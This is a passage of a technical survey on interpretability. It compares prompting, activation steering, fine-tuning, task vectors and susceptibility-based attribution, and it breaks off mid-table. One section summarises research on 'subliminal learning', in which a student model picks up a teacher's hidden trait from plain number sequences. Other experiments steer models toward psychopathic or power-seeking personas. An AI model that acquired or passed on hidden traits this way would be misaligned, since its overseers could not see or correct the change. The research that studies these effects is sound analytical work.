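A researcher could make a model flatter its users by filling the prompt with flattering answers, adding a steering vector or fine-tuning the model on flattery. Getting the same behaviour each time would not be enough to show that the same change had happened inside the model. The claim that it had is broader than the claim that concept directions share a geometry, because it also covers prompts, fine-tuning and weight-space task vectors. Part of the case for it is an equation that predicts behaviour from the prompt and the steering vector together, and most of the rest is algebra that rewrites one intervention as another.

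### Examples as evidence and steering as a prior

Bayesian inference describes how evidence should change a probability. One starts from the prior odds of one hypothesis against another, then multiplies them by how much better the first predicts the evidence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a language model as if it did this with concepts. Let $c$ be a target concept, such as a psychopathic persona, and $c'$ any behaviour that does not fit it. On a logarithmic scale, Bayes' rule for a prompt $x$ is a sum:

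$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

In practice, the model's "belief" in the persona is the probability it gives to answers that match the persona. Examples in the prompt change the last term because each answer in character is evidence for $c$. If each counted equally, $N$ examples would add an amount proportional to $N$. Earlier studies found that each additional example adds less, so Bigelow and colleagues make the amount proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$ instead.

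Steering acts on the prior. Here the account relies on the linear representation hypothesis, under which adding $m\,d$, a multiple of the concept direction $d$, raises the concept's log odds by the same amount for every prompt. A change of prior would have exactly this effect. Together, the two terms give

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = k\,m + b_0 + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $m$ is the steering strength, $k$ the effect of one unit of it, $b_0$ the prior log odds without steering and $\gamma$ the weight of the examples. The logistic function $\sigma$ then turns the log odds into a probability, as in a linear probe.

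The equation predicts that behaviour will shift suddenly as examples accumulate. Take $b_0=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, so that the log odds without steering are $-6+\sqrt N$. The probability of an answer in character is 0.2% with no examples and still only 1.8% with four, but between 16 and 64 examples it climbs from 12% to 88%. The log odds themselves never jump. The logistic function is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so steady growth in the log odds looks like a sudden conversion. The persona becomes more likely than not at

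$$N^* = \left[-\frac{k\,m+b_0}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

which is 36 examples here. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds brings this point forward to 16 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 delays it to 64.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on the 2024 model Llama 3.1 8B, in five persona domains: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They gave the model up to 128 examples of answers in character, then asked whether a new statement was something it would say. The answer that matched the persona was "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, so a general preference for one of the words could not produce the result.

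In each domain, they fitted the four constants to average probabilities, then used them to predict the averages at steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.98, averaged over the five domains, and 0.97 for the crossover points. They found similar results in a sentiment task where the examples had swapped labels, so the pattern extends beyond personas.

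The main finding is that the effects of steering and examples add up. Steering moved the curve sideways without changing its steepness, which means it did not make the model more or less responsive to examples. The equation describes averages, not single prompts, and holds only at moderate steering strengths. In Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at all. A good fit also does not show that steering changes a prior in any deeper sense, because any intervention that adds a constant to the log odds of answers in character would fit equally well, whether or not it acts on the same activations as the examples.

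In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) dispute that prompting and steering are equivalent. They prove that, under fairly general assumptions, a steered activation almost surely does not exactly match any activation that a prompt could produce. This does not show that the two differ by much, because there are only countably many prompts and a shifted vector would almost surely miss all of their activations even if it landed extremely close to one.

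Their measurements are more informative. As they added examples to the prompt, the model's behaviour came to resemble that of the steered model, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. So prompting and steering do not put the model in the same overall state, at least in the small models they used. The two interventions could still change one component of that state in the same way. Dozens of examples also change the topic, format and length of the text, and the total distance between activations includes the effects of all these changes, so it could hide a shared shift along one concept direction.

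### A prompt written as a weight update

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) makes a different argument, starting from a single layer. The first weight matrix $W$ of the feed-forward block multiplies the output of the attention block. That output is a vector $a$ when the model sees only the query, and $a'$ when other text comes before the query. The context therefore changes the product from $Wa$ to $Wa'$. Could a change in the weights have done the same without the context?

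It would have to satisfy $(W+\Delta W)\,a = Wa'$. Many matrices do, and the smallest of them, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a'-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying the matrix by $a$ confirms this, because $a^\top a$ cancels the denominator and leaves $W(a'-a)$, exactly the change that the context made. The matrix has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column vector and one row vector. In a real transformer block, $a'$ also bypasses the feed-forward block through the residual stream, so the transformer block needs a second correction, a bias of $a'-a$ added to its output. Dherin and colleagues compare this bias to a steering vector, and the rank-one matrix to the weight edits that other researchers use to change single facts in a model.

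Repeating the construction layer by layer reproduces the effect of the context on the whole network. Dherin and colleagues confirmed this in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where each prompt contains inputs and outputs of an unknown linear function. When they removed the context and patched the weights, the blocks' outputs matched the originals to about $10^{-6}$. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a version for blocks like those in Google's Gemma models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to other token positions but leaves models trained on language to later work.

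The result is exact partly because it requires few assumptions. It holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, which cannot learn from examples. The claim that the updates follow gradient descent calls for similar caution because, as Dherin and colleagues acknowledge, any sequence of weight changes can take that form if one chooses the loss to suit. Their comparison with fine-tuning is better evidence. They fine-tuned the feed-forward weights on the examples in the prompt and compared the resulting updates with those derived from the prompt. Both reduced the error in much the same way and pointed in similar directions in weight space, though again only for linear regression.

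A small example shows what the formula leaves open. Suppose that $W$ leaves vectors unchanged and that the context moves the layer's input from $a=(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The formula gives

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which adds the input's first coordinate to its second. A bias of $(0,1)$ would instead add 1 to the second coordinate of every input.

| Input without the context | Output with the rank-one update | Output with the bias shift |
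|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

The rank-one update and the bias both reproduce the effect of the context at $a$. At $(0,1)$, which is perpendicular to $a$, the rank-one update does nothing, while the bias still acts. At $(-1,0)$, their effects are opposite. We can't infer from either change what the context would have done to those other inputs, since that depends on how the attention heads respond to each new query.

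Dherin and colleagues compute a separate update for every query. They also looked for one fixed update that would work for all queries, by finding the best compromise over a sample of up to 100. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, as the sample grew, the compromise came to work almost as well on new queries as on those in the sample. A similar result in a language model would be much stronger evidence on whether a prompt acts like fine-tuning than the per-query formula, which is exact and so holds whatever the model does.

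### Steering as a change of bias

The bias in the example already has the form of a steering vector. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this to put steering and fine-tuning into one formula. A linear layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. An intervention can change either:

$$h_{\text{out}} = (W+m_1\Delta W)\,h + (b+m_2\Delta b)$$

Steering changes only the bias, so it adds the same vector whatever $h$ is. Fine-tuning the layer also changes $W$, so its effect varies with the input. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters by restricting $\Delta W$ to a product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, full fine-tuning adjusts almost 17 million numbers, rank-one LoRA adjusts 8,192, and a steering vector adjusts 4,096.

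Rank-one LoRA comes closest to steering. It adds a fixed direction multiplied by the input's dot product with a second learned vector. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), which studies image generators, describes rank-one LoRA as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

A steering vector and a bias can have the same effect in a finished model but receive different gradients during training. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) compares these gradients. A vector added to the residual stream receives the gradient at that point directly. For a bias inside a block, the gradient first passes through the Jacobian of the block's nonlinear part, which can shrink or block some directions. For instance, if a unit is switched off, the bias that feeds it may receive no gradient. Training a steering vector can therefore find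 a change that training a bias in the same way would miss.

Xu and colleagues also compared the interventions in practice on two 2024 models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used questions about psychopathy, open-ended questions about seeking power and ten other concepts. For each question, they took two opposed answers and measured preference, the log of the ratio of the answers' probabilities, and utility, the log odds that the model would give either answer. They used utility as a sign of whether the model could still do the task.

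As the strength increased, steering, LoRA and fine-tuning produced similar curves. Preference rose almost linearly, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell on both sides. The paper's explanation is that strong interventions push activations out of the region that the later layers learned to handle during training. In most cases, curves based on this idea accounted for more than 95% of the variation, but the preference curve has nine adjustable parameters, so the close fit is a weak test of the explanation.

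Methods with similar curves can also differ greatly in success. On the psychopathy questions, Gemma's accuracy was 50% without intervention and 53% with a mean difference as the steering vector. It was 97 to 99% with trained steering vectors and 99 to 100% with trained weight changes. So on this narrow task, adding a constant vector could raise accuracy almost as much as changing the weights, but the mean difference, which is the usual choice of vector, barely raised it.

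Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, found a clear case of the same problem in a small network that controls an agent moving through a grid. They wanted the agent to prefer the upper of two routes to a goal. It took that route 43% of the time without intervention, 41% with a mean-difference vector and 86% after fine-tuning. Before the fork, the network's activations are the same whichever route the agent will take, so their difference is zero. Later activations differ, but they reflect where the agent ended up rather than what made it turn. A vector computed from gradients, which differ between the two actions at the fork, raised the figure to 82%. The paper did not test language models, but contrastive activation addition may have a similar weakness because it records activations at the answer letter, when the choice is already in the text.

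How much of fine-tuning could steering replace in principle? Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, study the type of feed-forward block in most current models, which computes

$$W_d\left[\phi(W_g h)\odot (W_u h)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For small changes, shifting $h$ before the block has effects of the same form as changing $W_g$ and $W_u$. It has no counterpart to a change in $W_d$, which alters the output directly. A shift after the block can cover that change. If it comes after the block's output has rejoined the residual stream, it can cover changes in the attention block too.

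Adila and colleagues trained shifts at this last point and came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average across tasks and models, while training only 0.04% as many parameters. Their "steering" adds a small learned function of the activation rather than one fixed vector, so the shift can vary with the input, as the effect of a weight change does. The result shows that changes to activations can substitute for fine-tuning, but not that a constant steering vector can.

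Even this broader kind of steering cannot produce every change on its own. Suppose a layer computes $x+F(x)$, where $F(x)$ equals $x$ for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, and the task requires $2x+F(x)$. At $x=-1$ the output should change from −1 to −2, and at $x=1$ from 2 to 3. Fine-tuning the weight on $F$ has no effect at −1, where $F$ is zero. Doubling the whole output, as a linear steering function could, gives the right answer at −1 but 4 instead of 3 at 1. A constant shift also fails, because it would have to be −1 in one case and +1 in the other. Halving $F$ with a weight change and then doubling the total with steering gives the required $2x+F(x)$.

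In real models, Adila and colleagues found that training both at once gave up to 3.8% better results than training either alone, provided they forced the two to learn different directions. Without this constraint, both learned much the same thing early in training and the gain was small. This overlap suggests that the two methods often produce similar changes, though each can also make changes that the other cannot.

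### Adding and subtracting what fine-tuning did

A weight-space task vector represents the whole change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Researchers can add these vectors to combine tasks, or subtract one to remove a task, as Ilharco and colleagues did with toxicity. They can also use them for analogies. For example, they can estimate the vector for informal French by subtracting the formal English vector from the informal English one and adding the result to the formal French vector. If this works, fine-tuning changed the weights in separable parts, much like the parts that activations would have under the linear representation hypothesis.

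A plain weight-space task vector also contains changes that have little to do with the behaviour of interest. Fine-tuning on flattering answers may teach a model to write short replies, if the training answers were short. Contrastive weight steering, which Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger proposed in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, deals with this much as a mean difference does. One fine-tunes the same original model twice, once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite, and subtracts:

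$$w = (\theta_+ - \theta_{\text{pre}}) - (\theta_- - \theta_{\text{pre}}) = \theta_+ - \theta_-$$

For example, a weight might start at 1.0 and move to 1.5 after fine-tuning on flattery, or to 1.1 after fine-tuning on candour. If both runs share a shift of 0.3 towards short replies, and the contrast between flattery and candour adds 0.2 in the first run and subtracts 0.2 in the second, subtracting the candour shift from the flattery shift leaves 0.4, all of it due to the contrast. The flattery shift alone would be 0.5, of which 0.3 is irrelevant. As with activations, how well the shared shift cancels depends on how closely the two datasets match in other respects. Unlike a constant vector added to activations, the weight change can affect every input differently.

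This arithmetic only works on task vectors from the same original model. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, propose that fine-tuning on a given task nevertheless makes the same change in every model, and that each weight-space task vector expresses this change in the model's own coordinates. To test this, they needed a measurement that does not depend on those coordinates.

Park and Cho worked with vision–language models, which convert images and text into vectors so that an image and a matching description have a high cosine similarity. For each task, they chose a fixed set of images and a fixed text prompt for each class. They measured the similarity of every image to every prompt before and after fine-tuning the image encoder. The task descriptor is the table of differences. For example, if the similarity between a satellite photograph and the prompt for "forest" rose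 from 0.20 to 0.31, the entry for that pair would be 0.11. The table has the same shape for every model, so they could compare descriptors directly.

Across six models and eight tasks, the descriptors of different models fine-tuned on the same task had a mean cosine similarity of 0.473, compared with 0.227 for one model fine-tuned on different tasks. The effect of fine-tuning on the descriptors therefore depends on the task and not just on the model. There were exceptions, such as two tasks that both involve satellite or aerial images. Their descriptors had a cosine similarity of 0.573, higher than the mean for different models fine-tuned on the same task.

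A cosine of 0.473 also means the descriptors are far from identical. If each descriptor is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated part specific to the model, this implies that the specific part is slightly larger than the shared one. The shared part is still useful. When Park and Cho edited one model to match descriptors from two others, its improvements on the two tasks were 80% and 74% of what its own descriptors would have given. A random descriptor of the same size gave no improvement.

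However, the descriptor records only behaviour. It contains changes in the match between images and text, but nothing about how the encoder produced them. Any change to an image's vector that is perpendicular to all the chosen prompts does not appear in the table. Park and Cho say that matching a descriptor is a weaker requirement than reproducing the fine-tuned encoder. Their own methods illustrate this, because they could match the same descriptors by altering the model's last layer or by training a low-rank adapter for its image encoder, which change the weights differently.

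### From equal behaviour to equal mechanism

When two interventions produce the same behaviour, what that reveals about their mechanisms depends on which inputs researchers compare. In the two-dimensional example, agreement at $a$ was certain because both changes were chosen to produce the same output there. Agreement at other inputs would have ruled out some possible mechanisms. Even a match on many new inputs would leave others possible, since later layers can turn different activations into the same answer. To show that two interventions make the same internal change, researchers have to measure the change inside the model.

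*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) studies an odd effect of fine-tuning. A prompt gives a "teacher" model some trait, and the teacher then writes sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers picks up the trait, although the numbers contain no reference to it. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the shift in the student's residual stream became increasingly aligned with the teacher's steering vector for the trait. For students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the alignment stayed at about 0.1. This is the most direct support for the view, because a prompt, a steering vector and a weight update seem to involve the same direction here. However, the training data was unusual in that it offered little else about the trait to learn.

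*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports an opposite case. Building a steering direction into a model's weights changed its behaviour, and further fine-tuning then brought back some of the old behaviour, in some runs a substantial part of it. Yet fine-tuning barely reversed the edit. On average, the weights recovered only 0.4% of their original strength along the steering direction, and in no run more than 2%. Fine-tuning changed the weights along this direction 2.9 times as much as along random ones, but this change was almost at right angles to the one that would have undone the edit. A test of the model's answers alone would not have shown that the old behaviour had partly returned through a different change to the weights.

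## The view that each method measures a response to a small change

The views so far cover activations, prompts and fine-tuning but not individual training examples, so they leave out influence functions. A third view starts with these. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more, and researchers can estimate the same kind of response for a word in the prompt or an attention head. If every method measured such a response, the common framework would be attribution, which means dividing responsibility for an output among the things that contributed to it.

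### Inputs, training examples and components

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that three research communities have been working on the same problem. Feature attribution scores parts of the input, such as words or pixels. Training data attribution scores training examples, and component attribution scores parts of the network, such as neurons or attention heads. Researchers compute all these scores with the same three techniques.

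| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Model components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Occlusion: cover part of an image and run the model again | Leave-one-out: retrain without one example | Causal tracing: corrupt a run, then restore one component's activation |
| Gradients | Vanilla gradients: the slope of the output in each pixel | Influence functions | Attribution patching: estimate from a gradient what replacing an activation would do |
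| Linear approximation | LIME: fit a linear model to outputs with features present or absent | Datamodels: fit one to outputs of models trained on different subsets | COAR: fit one to outputs with different components removed |

Let $s_i$ be the strength of part $i$, with 1 for present and 0 for removed. Perturbation measures the output $f$ at $s_i=1$ minus its value at $s_i=0$. A gradient gives the slope of $f$ at $s_i=1$, which predicts this difference without removing anything. Linear approximation switches different combinations of parts on and off, fits $f\approx b+\sum_i c_i s_i$, and uses the coefficients $c_i$ as scores. If $f$ is linear, all the scores agree.

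The methods can disagree when parts of the model can substitute for each other. Suppose that either of two heads can produce the right answer alone, so that $f=s_1+s_2-s_1s_2$. With both heads present, removing one changes nothing and the gradient for each is zero, but a linear fit over the four combinations gives each head a score of 0.5. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how the language model Pythia-1B matches brackets. Removing all eight heads in its first layer had a far larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

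The framework of Zhang, Han and colleagues classifies methods by how they compute a score. It has no equation for converting one kind of score into another, so researchers couldn't use it to infer which attention heads matter from a list of influential training documents. Such a conversion would require a quantity that depends on both the data and the component.

### From a shift in the data to a covariance

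*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of the response to a small change, called the susceptibility. In physics, magnetic susceptibility is how much a material's magnetisation changes when the external magnetic field gets slightly stronger. The susceptibility of a language model's component is likewise how much some property of that component changes when the data change slightly.

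The calculation starts with a probability distribution over weights near the trained weights $w^\star$:

$$p(w)\propto\exp\left(-n\beta L(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^\star\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $L$ is the average loss on the training data, $n\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution avoids weights with a high loss, and $\gamma$ sets how close it stays to the trained model. A small shift in the data, such as replacing a fraction $h$ of it with computer code, changes the loss to $L+h\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L$ is the loss on code minus the loss on the original data.

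The last quantity needed is $\phi(w)$, which describes a component. For an attention head, Baker and colleagues hold all other weights at their trained values and let $\phi$ be the rise in loss as the head's weights vary. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of $\phi$ changes with $h$, divided by $n\beta$.

To compute it, write the average as a ratio, $\langle\phi\rangle_h=N(h)/Z(h)$, with

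$$N(h)=\int\phi\,e^{-n\beta(L+h\Delta L)}\rho\,dw,\qquad Z(h)=\int e^{-n\beta(L+h\Delta L)}\rho\,dw$$

where $\rho$ is the Gaussian factor that keeps the weights near $w^\star$. Differentiating either integral brings down a factor of $-n\beta\,\Delta L$. At $h=0$ this gives $N'/Z=-n\beta\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle$ and $Z'/Z=-n\beta\langle\Delta L\rangle$, and the quotient rule combines them:

$$\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle_h}{dh}=\frac{N'}{Z}-\frac{N}{Z}\frac{Z'}{Z}=-n\beta\left[\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle-\langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\right]$$

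The bracket is a covariance, so the susceptibility is

$$\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L).$$

This means we don't have to train a model on the shifted data. We can instead sample weights from the original distribution, record $\phi$ and $\Delta L$ for each sample, and measure how the two vary together.

For example, suppose the weights have only two possible settings, A and B, which are equally likely. Let $\phi$ be 0 at A and 2 at B, and let $\Delta L$ be −1 at A and 1 at B. The average of $\phi$ is 1, the covariance is 1 and the susceptibility is −1. With $n\beta=1$ and $h=0.1$, the formula predicts an average of 0.9. The average falls because the change makes A, where $\phi$ is lower, more likely. Calculating the new probabilities directly gives 45% for B, and so the same average to two decimal places.

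### How the influence function follows

The same derivation works for any quantity $f$ and any change to the data. If the change gives extra weight to one training example with loss $\ell$, the response is $-\mathrm{Cov}(f,\ell)$. Kreer, Wu and colleagues call this the Bayesian influence function in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025).

Two approximations turn it into the ordinary influence function. Let $\delta$ be the displacement from the trained weights. Near a minimum, the total loss is roughly a constant plus $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, so the distribution of $\delta$ is roughly Gaussian with covariance $H^{-1}$. For small displacements, $f$ and $\ell$ are roughly linear, with changes of $\nabla f\cdot\delta$ and $\nabla\ell\cdot\delta$. Therefore

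$$-\mathrm{Cov}(f,\ell)\approx-\nabla f^\top\,\langle\delta\delta^\top\rangle\,\nabla\ell=-\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell.$$

If the distribution also includes the term with $\gamma$, the inverse becomes $(H+\gamma I)^{-1}$, which gives the damped influence function. Damping therefore amounts to assuming that the weights stay near their current values.

The reduction requires an invertible Hessian. Neural networks are usually singular, which means that many different weights compute the same function and the loss has directions with no curvature. For a single weight with loss $w^4$, the curvature at the minimum is zero, so $H^{-1}$ does not exist. Damping replaces it with $1/\gamma$, which is 10 for $\gamma=0.1$ and 100 for $\gamma=0.01$, although the model has not changed. By contrast, the distribution proportional to $e^{-w^4}$ has a variance of about 0.34, and adding either damping term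 barely changes it.

Sampling doesn't always remove the problem. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$ and the weights start at a minimum, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount keeps the loss at zero however far the weights move. Only $\gamma$ then limits how far the samples spread in this direction. A test question whose loss varies along it would get a score that depends on $\gamma$, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous account of how to choose $\gamma$.

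They checked their estimates by retraining a small image classifier on many random subsets of its data and comparing the actual losses with the predicted ones. Sampling did about as well as EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used. Sampling did worse when they fine-tuned a language model, Pythia-14M, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling. For the largest Pythia models they tested, sampling was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, but they didn't compare accuracy because retraining would have taken too much compute.

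### Groups of heads and groups of tokens

Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for a transformer with three million weights, two layers and 16 attention heads. They built a table with one row per token in context and one column per head. Each entry measures how the head responds when that token counts slightly more in the data. They then used principal component analysis to find which heads responded alike.

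The main pattern was the same for every head and concerned where words begin and end. It accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next component separated the induction circuit from the other heads. This circuit continues repeated text. For example, if "Prior Art" has appeared once, it predicts "Art" the next time "Prior" appears. The same separation appeared in four models trained from different random starting points. A third component picked out some heads that match brackets, though less clearly.

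The component that isolated the induction circuit explained less than 2% of the variance in either layer, and earlier work had already identified the circuit by removing heads. The result therefore shows that susceptibilities can recover known structure, but it is weaker evidence that they would reveal unknown structure.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M and looked for groups of tokens instead of groups of heads. They computed a vector of susceptibilities, one per head, for each of 780,000 tokens in context. They then linked each token to its nearest neighbours, searched for clusters with many internal links and few external ones, and found 510. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from those used for emphasis, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a cluster when they followed a subject.

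The proposed explanation is that each token's vector is a sum over patterns in the data. Each term is the strength with which a pattern accounts for the token in its context, multiplied by the model's response to that pattern. The strength depends only on the text, and the response is the same for every token. If each pattern accounts for two tokens about equally strongly, their vectors should therefore be similar. This can't be checked directly because nobody knows the true probability of every token in every context.

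Gordon and colleagues also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. They counted a match if a feature was unusually active on a cluster's tokens and had low activity on tokens from randomly chosen other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. The features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, because they were available for that model, and this mismatch may have lowered the number of matches. But some clusters contain a single token in similar contexts, such as the opening bracket before a multiple-choice option, and two methods could agree on these because the text is so regular. Gordon and colleagues caution that a match is not a one-to-one correspondence, since several features are active on any token but each token belongs to at most one cluster.

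### Choosing data for a wanted change

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data alters a model, one can also run the prediction backwards. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, collect the properties of the components in a vector $\mu$ and the changes to the data in a vector $h$. With $\chi$ as the matrix of susceptibilities,

$$d\mu=\chi\,dh,\qquad dh_{\text{opt}}=\chi^\dagger d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

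where $\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change to the data that achieves the target. If no available change affects a property, this method can't alter it.

Researchers first tried to control the induction circuit in the three-million-parameter model. They used the susceptibility table to find the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, then retrained the model with different weights on those tokens in the loss, four times for each setting. With a weight of zero, the circuit hardly formed. With weights of two and four, it formed earlier, and models trained with the highest weight often had three induction heads, whereas ordinary training usually produced one. But these tokens are mostly repeats of earlier text, so someone might have guessed without using susceptibilities that a model not trained to predict repeated text won't learn to continue it.

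Their experiment with parentheses is harder to explain this way. Small transformers learned to tell correctly nested strings, such as "(())", from incorrect ones. The training data contained no strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not nested. A model could therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting or just by counting parentheses. Testing it on the excluded strings showed which rule it had learned, because only a model that checks nesting rejects them.

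To steer training towards one rule, Wang and Murfet used the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights around a solution. When two solutions have equal loss, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lower coefficient. Their method relies on the hypothesis that ordinary training has a similar bias. They used susceptibilities to find strings that would raise one solution's coefficient more than the other's, generated more such strings, and retrained 100 models on each dataset.

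| Training data | Mean accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" strings raised the coefficient of the nesting solution and barely changed that of the counting solution, as predicted, and all 100 models learned to count. The "almost equal" strings, which were meant to make counting harder, lowered both coefficients, but lowered that of nesting more. More models learned nesting, but not for the reason Wang and Murfet had predicted. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a first-order estimate. Both rules treat all the added strings alike, so the experiment influenced how the models generalise without showing them which rule to follow. But the "almost equal" result shows that a successful intervention doesn't confirm the predicted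 mechanism.

### Scale, sampling and reproducibility

Estimating susceptibilities is expensive because each component needs its own samples. Baker and colleagues estimate that covering all 384 attention heads at a single point in training costs about \$2,000 for Pythia-410M and \$5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. They see no fundamental obstacle to applying the method to models with ten billion weights, and they point out that researchers already accept similar costs for EK-FAC. But they say it is still unknown whether the method can find complex structure in large models. Gordon and colleagues found that their clusters, unlike random groups of tokens, remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion weights. However, they found only 241 to 358 clusters when they searched the larger models directly, and they have not tested the method on the most advanced models.

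A more basic problem is that the samples may not describe the trained model at all. The usual sampler takes gradient steps and adds random noise to each. Ji and colleagues found that, with standard settings on Pythia-1B, this sampler moved each weight by several times a weight's typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, the loss no longer affected the result, which depended only on the Gaussian term around the trained weights.

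Ji and colleagues therefore drew small random changes and checked that each one left the predictions almost intact. For the smallest changes, the average rise in loss was within 0.04% of an estimate based on curvature alone. Beyond curvature, the usual sampler mostly picked up a trend common to the whole model, which did not show what a particular component did. This weakens the case for replacing influence functions with sampling, because curvature gives nearly the whole answer near the trained model, and samples from further away may describe a different model. However, they measured learning coefficients, not susceptibilities, and studied one model on one artificial task.

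A susceptibility is an average over samples around one set of weights, so it doesn't show whether a model would respond the same way if training were continued from those weights several times. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) measured this for a different kind of change, a brief increase in weight decay (a pressure towards smaller weights) in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. The response was highly reproducible compared with the differences between saved versions of the model.

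That result is encouraging for response measurements in general, but Truong's is not. Truong found 15 statistics of the weights, activations and gradients that predicted differences in response within a training run, then used them to match models from separate runs that would respond alike. The statistics improved the matches by 16.1% over weight size and loss alone, but scrambled versions did at least as well in 30% of the control trials.

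The four training runs of Baker and colleagues and the retrained models of Wang and Murfet give a partial answer. They show that the same groups of heads can reappear and that changes to the data can have repeatable effects, but not how much an individual susceptibility would vary if training continued from the same point.

### Where steering vectors and probes fit

Steering fits the frame easily when the steering vector is small. If $f$ is the behaviour of interest, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation $h$ gives

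$$f(h+\alpha v)\approx f(h)+\alpha\,\nabla_h f\cdot v.$$

The steering vector $v$ is the change, and $\nabla_h f\cdot v$ is the response per unit of strength. Weight changes also fit this view. Ji and colleagues note that changing a component's weights has exactly the same effect as keeping the original weights and adding to the residual stream the change in output that the new weights would have caused.

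Useful steering vectors are often not small, so the formula may not predict their effects. Still, some evidence suggests that responses to small changes remain informative. In Pythia-1B, the response to slightly rescaling a component's output tracked the effect of removing the component almost exactly during training, with a partial rank correlation of 0.97. This agreement should fail for a component that backs up another. Xu and colleagues also found that steering had a nearly linear effect at low strengths.

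The formula also doesn't explain why a mean difference should make a good steering vector. It gives the response to any vector, but a mean difference is computed by comparing activations, without measuring how the output responds. In Poupart and colleagues' grid experiment, a vector computed from gradients changed the agent's route, but a mean difference did not.

Linear probes fit this view less well, because a probe's score, $w\cdot h$, describes an activation without requiring any change. Wang and Murfet distinguish a model's state, which activations and sparse-autoencoder features describe, from its sensitivity, which susceptibilities describe. A probe score can serve as the quantity $f$ in an influence function, but then the influence function measures the response, and the probe only defines $f$.

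A model can also contain information that it has not learned to use. Ji and colleagues trained a probe to recover how deeply brackets were nested from activations in Pythia-1B. When the model still had its initial random weights, the probe already explained 86% of the variation in nesting depth for strings with two kinds of bracket. The distance to the last unmatched opening bracket was almost impossible to recover before the model was trained, but a probe explained 68% of its variation by the end of training. Because both probes did well on the finished model, testing only that model would not have shown which information training had added.

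## The view that the methods answer different questions, and what a combined account would need

Ji and colleagues' probe succeeded even on an untrained model. Sceptics of a combined account think this kind of problem is general. In their view, probes, steering vectors and influence functions are used to answer different questions, so their results need not match. A difference between the probe direction and the steering vector for honesty may therefore reveal nothing about the model.

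### Three levels of causal claim

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make this case using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal claims, with refusal as an example. Associational claims describe what occurs together, interventional claims describe what happens when someone changes something, and counterfactual claims describe what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

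| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
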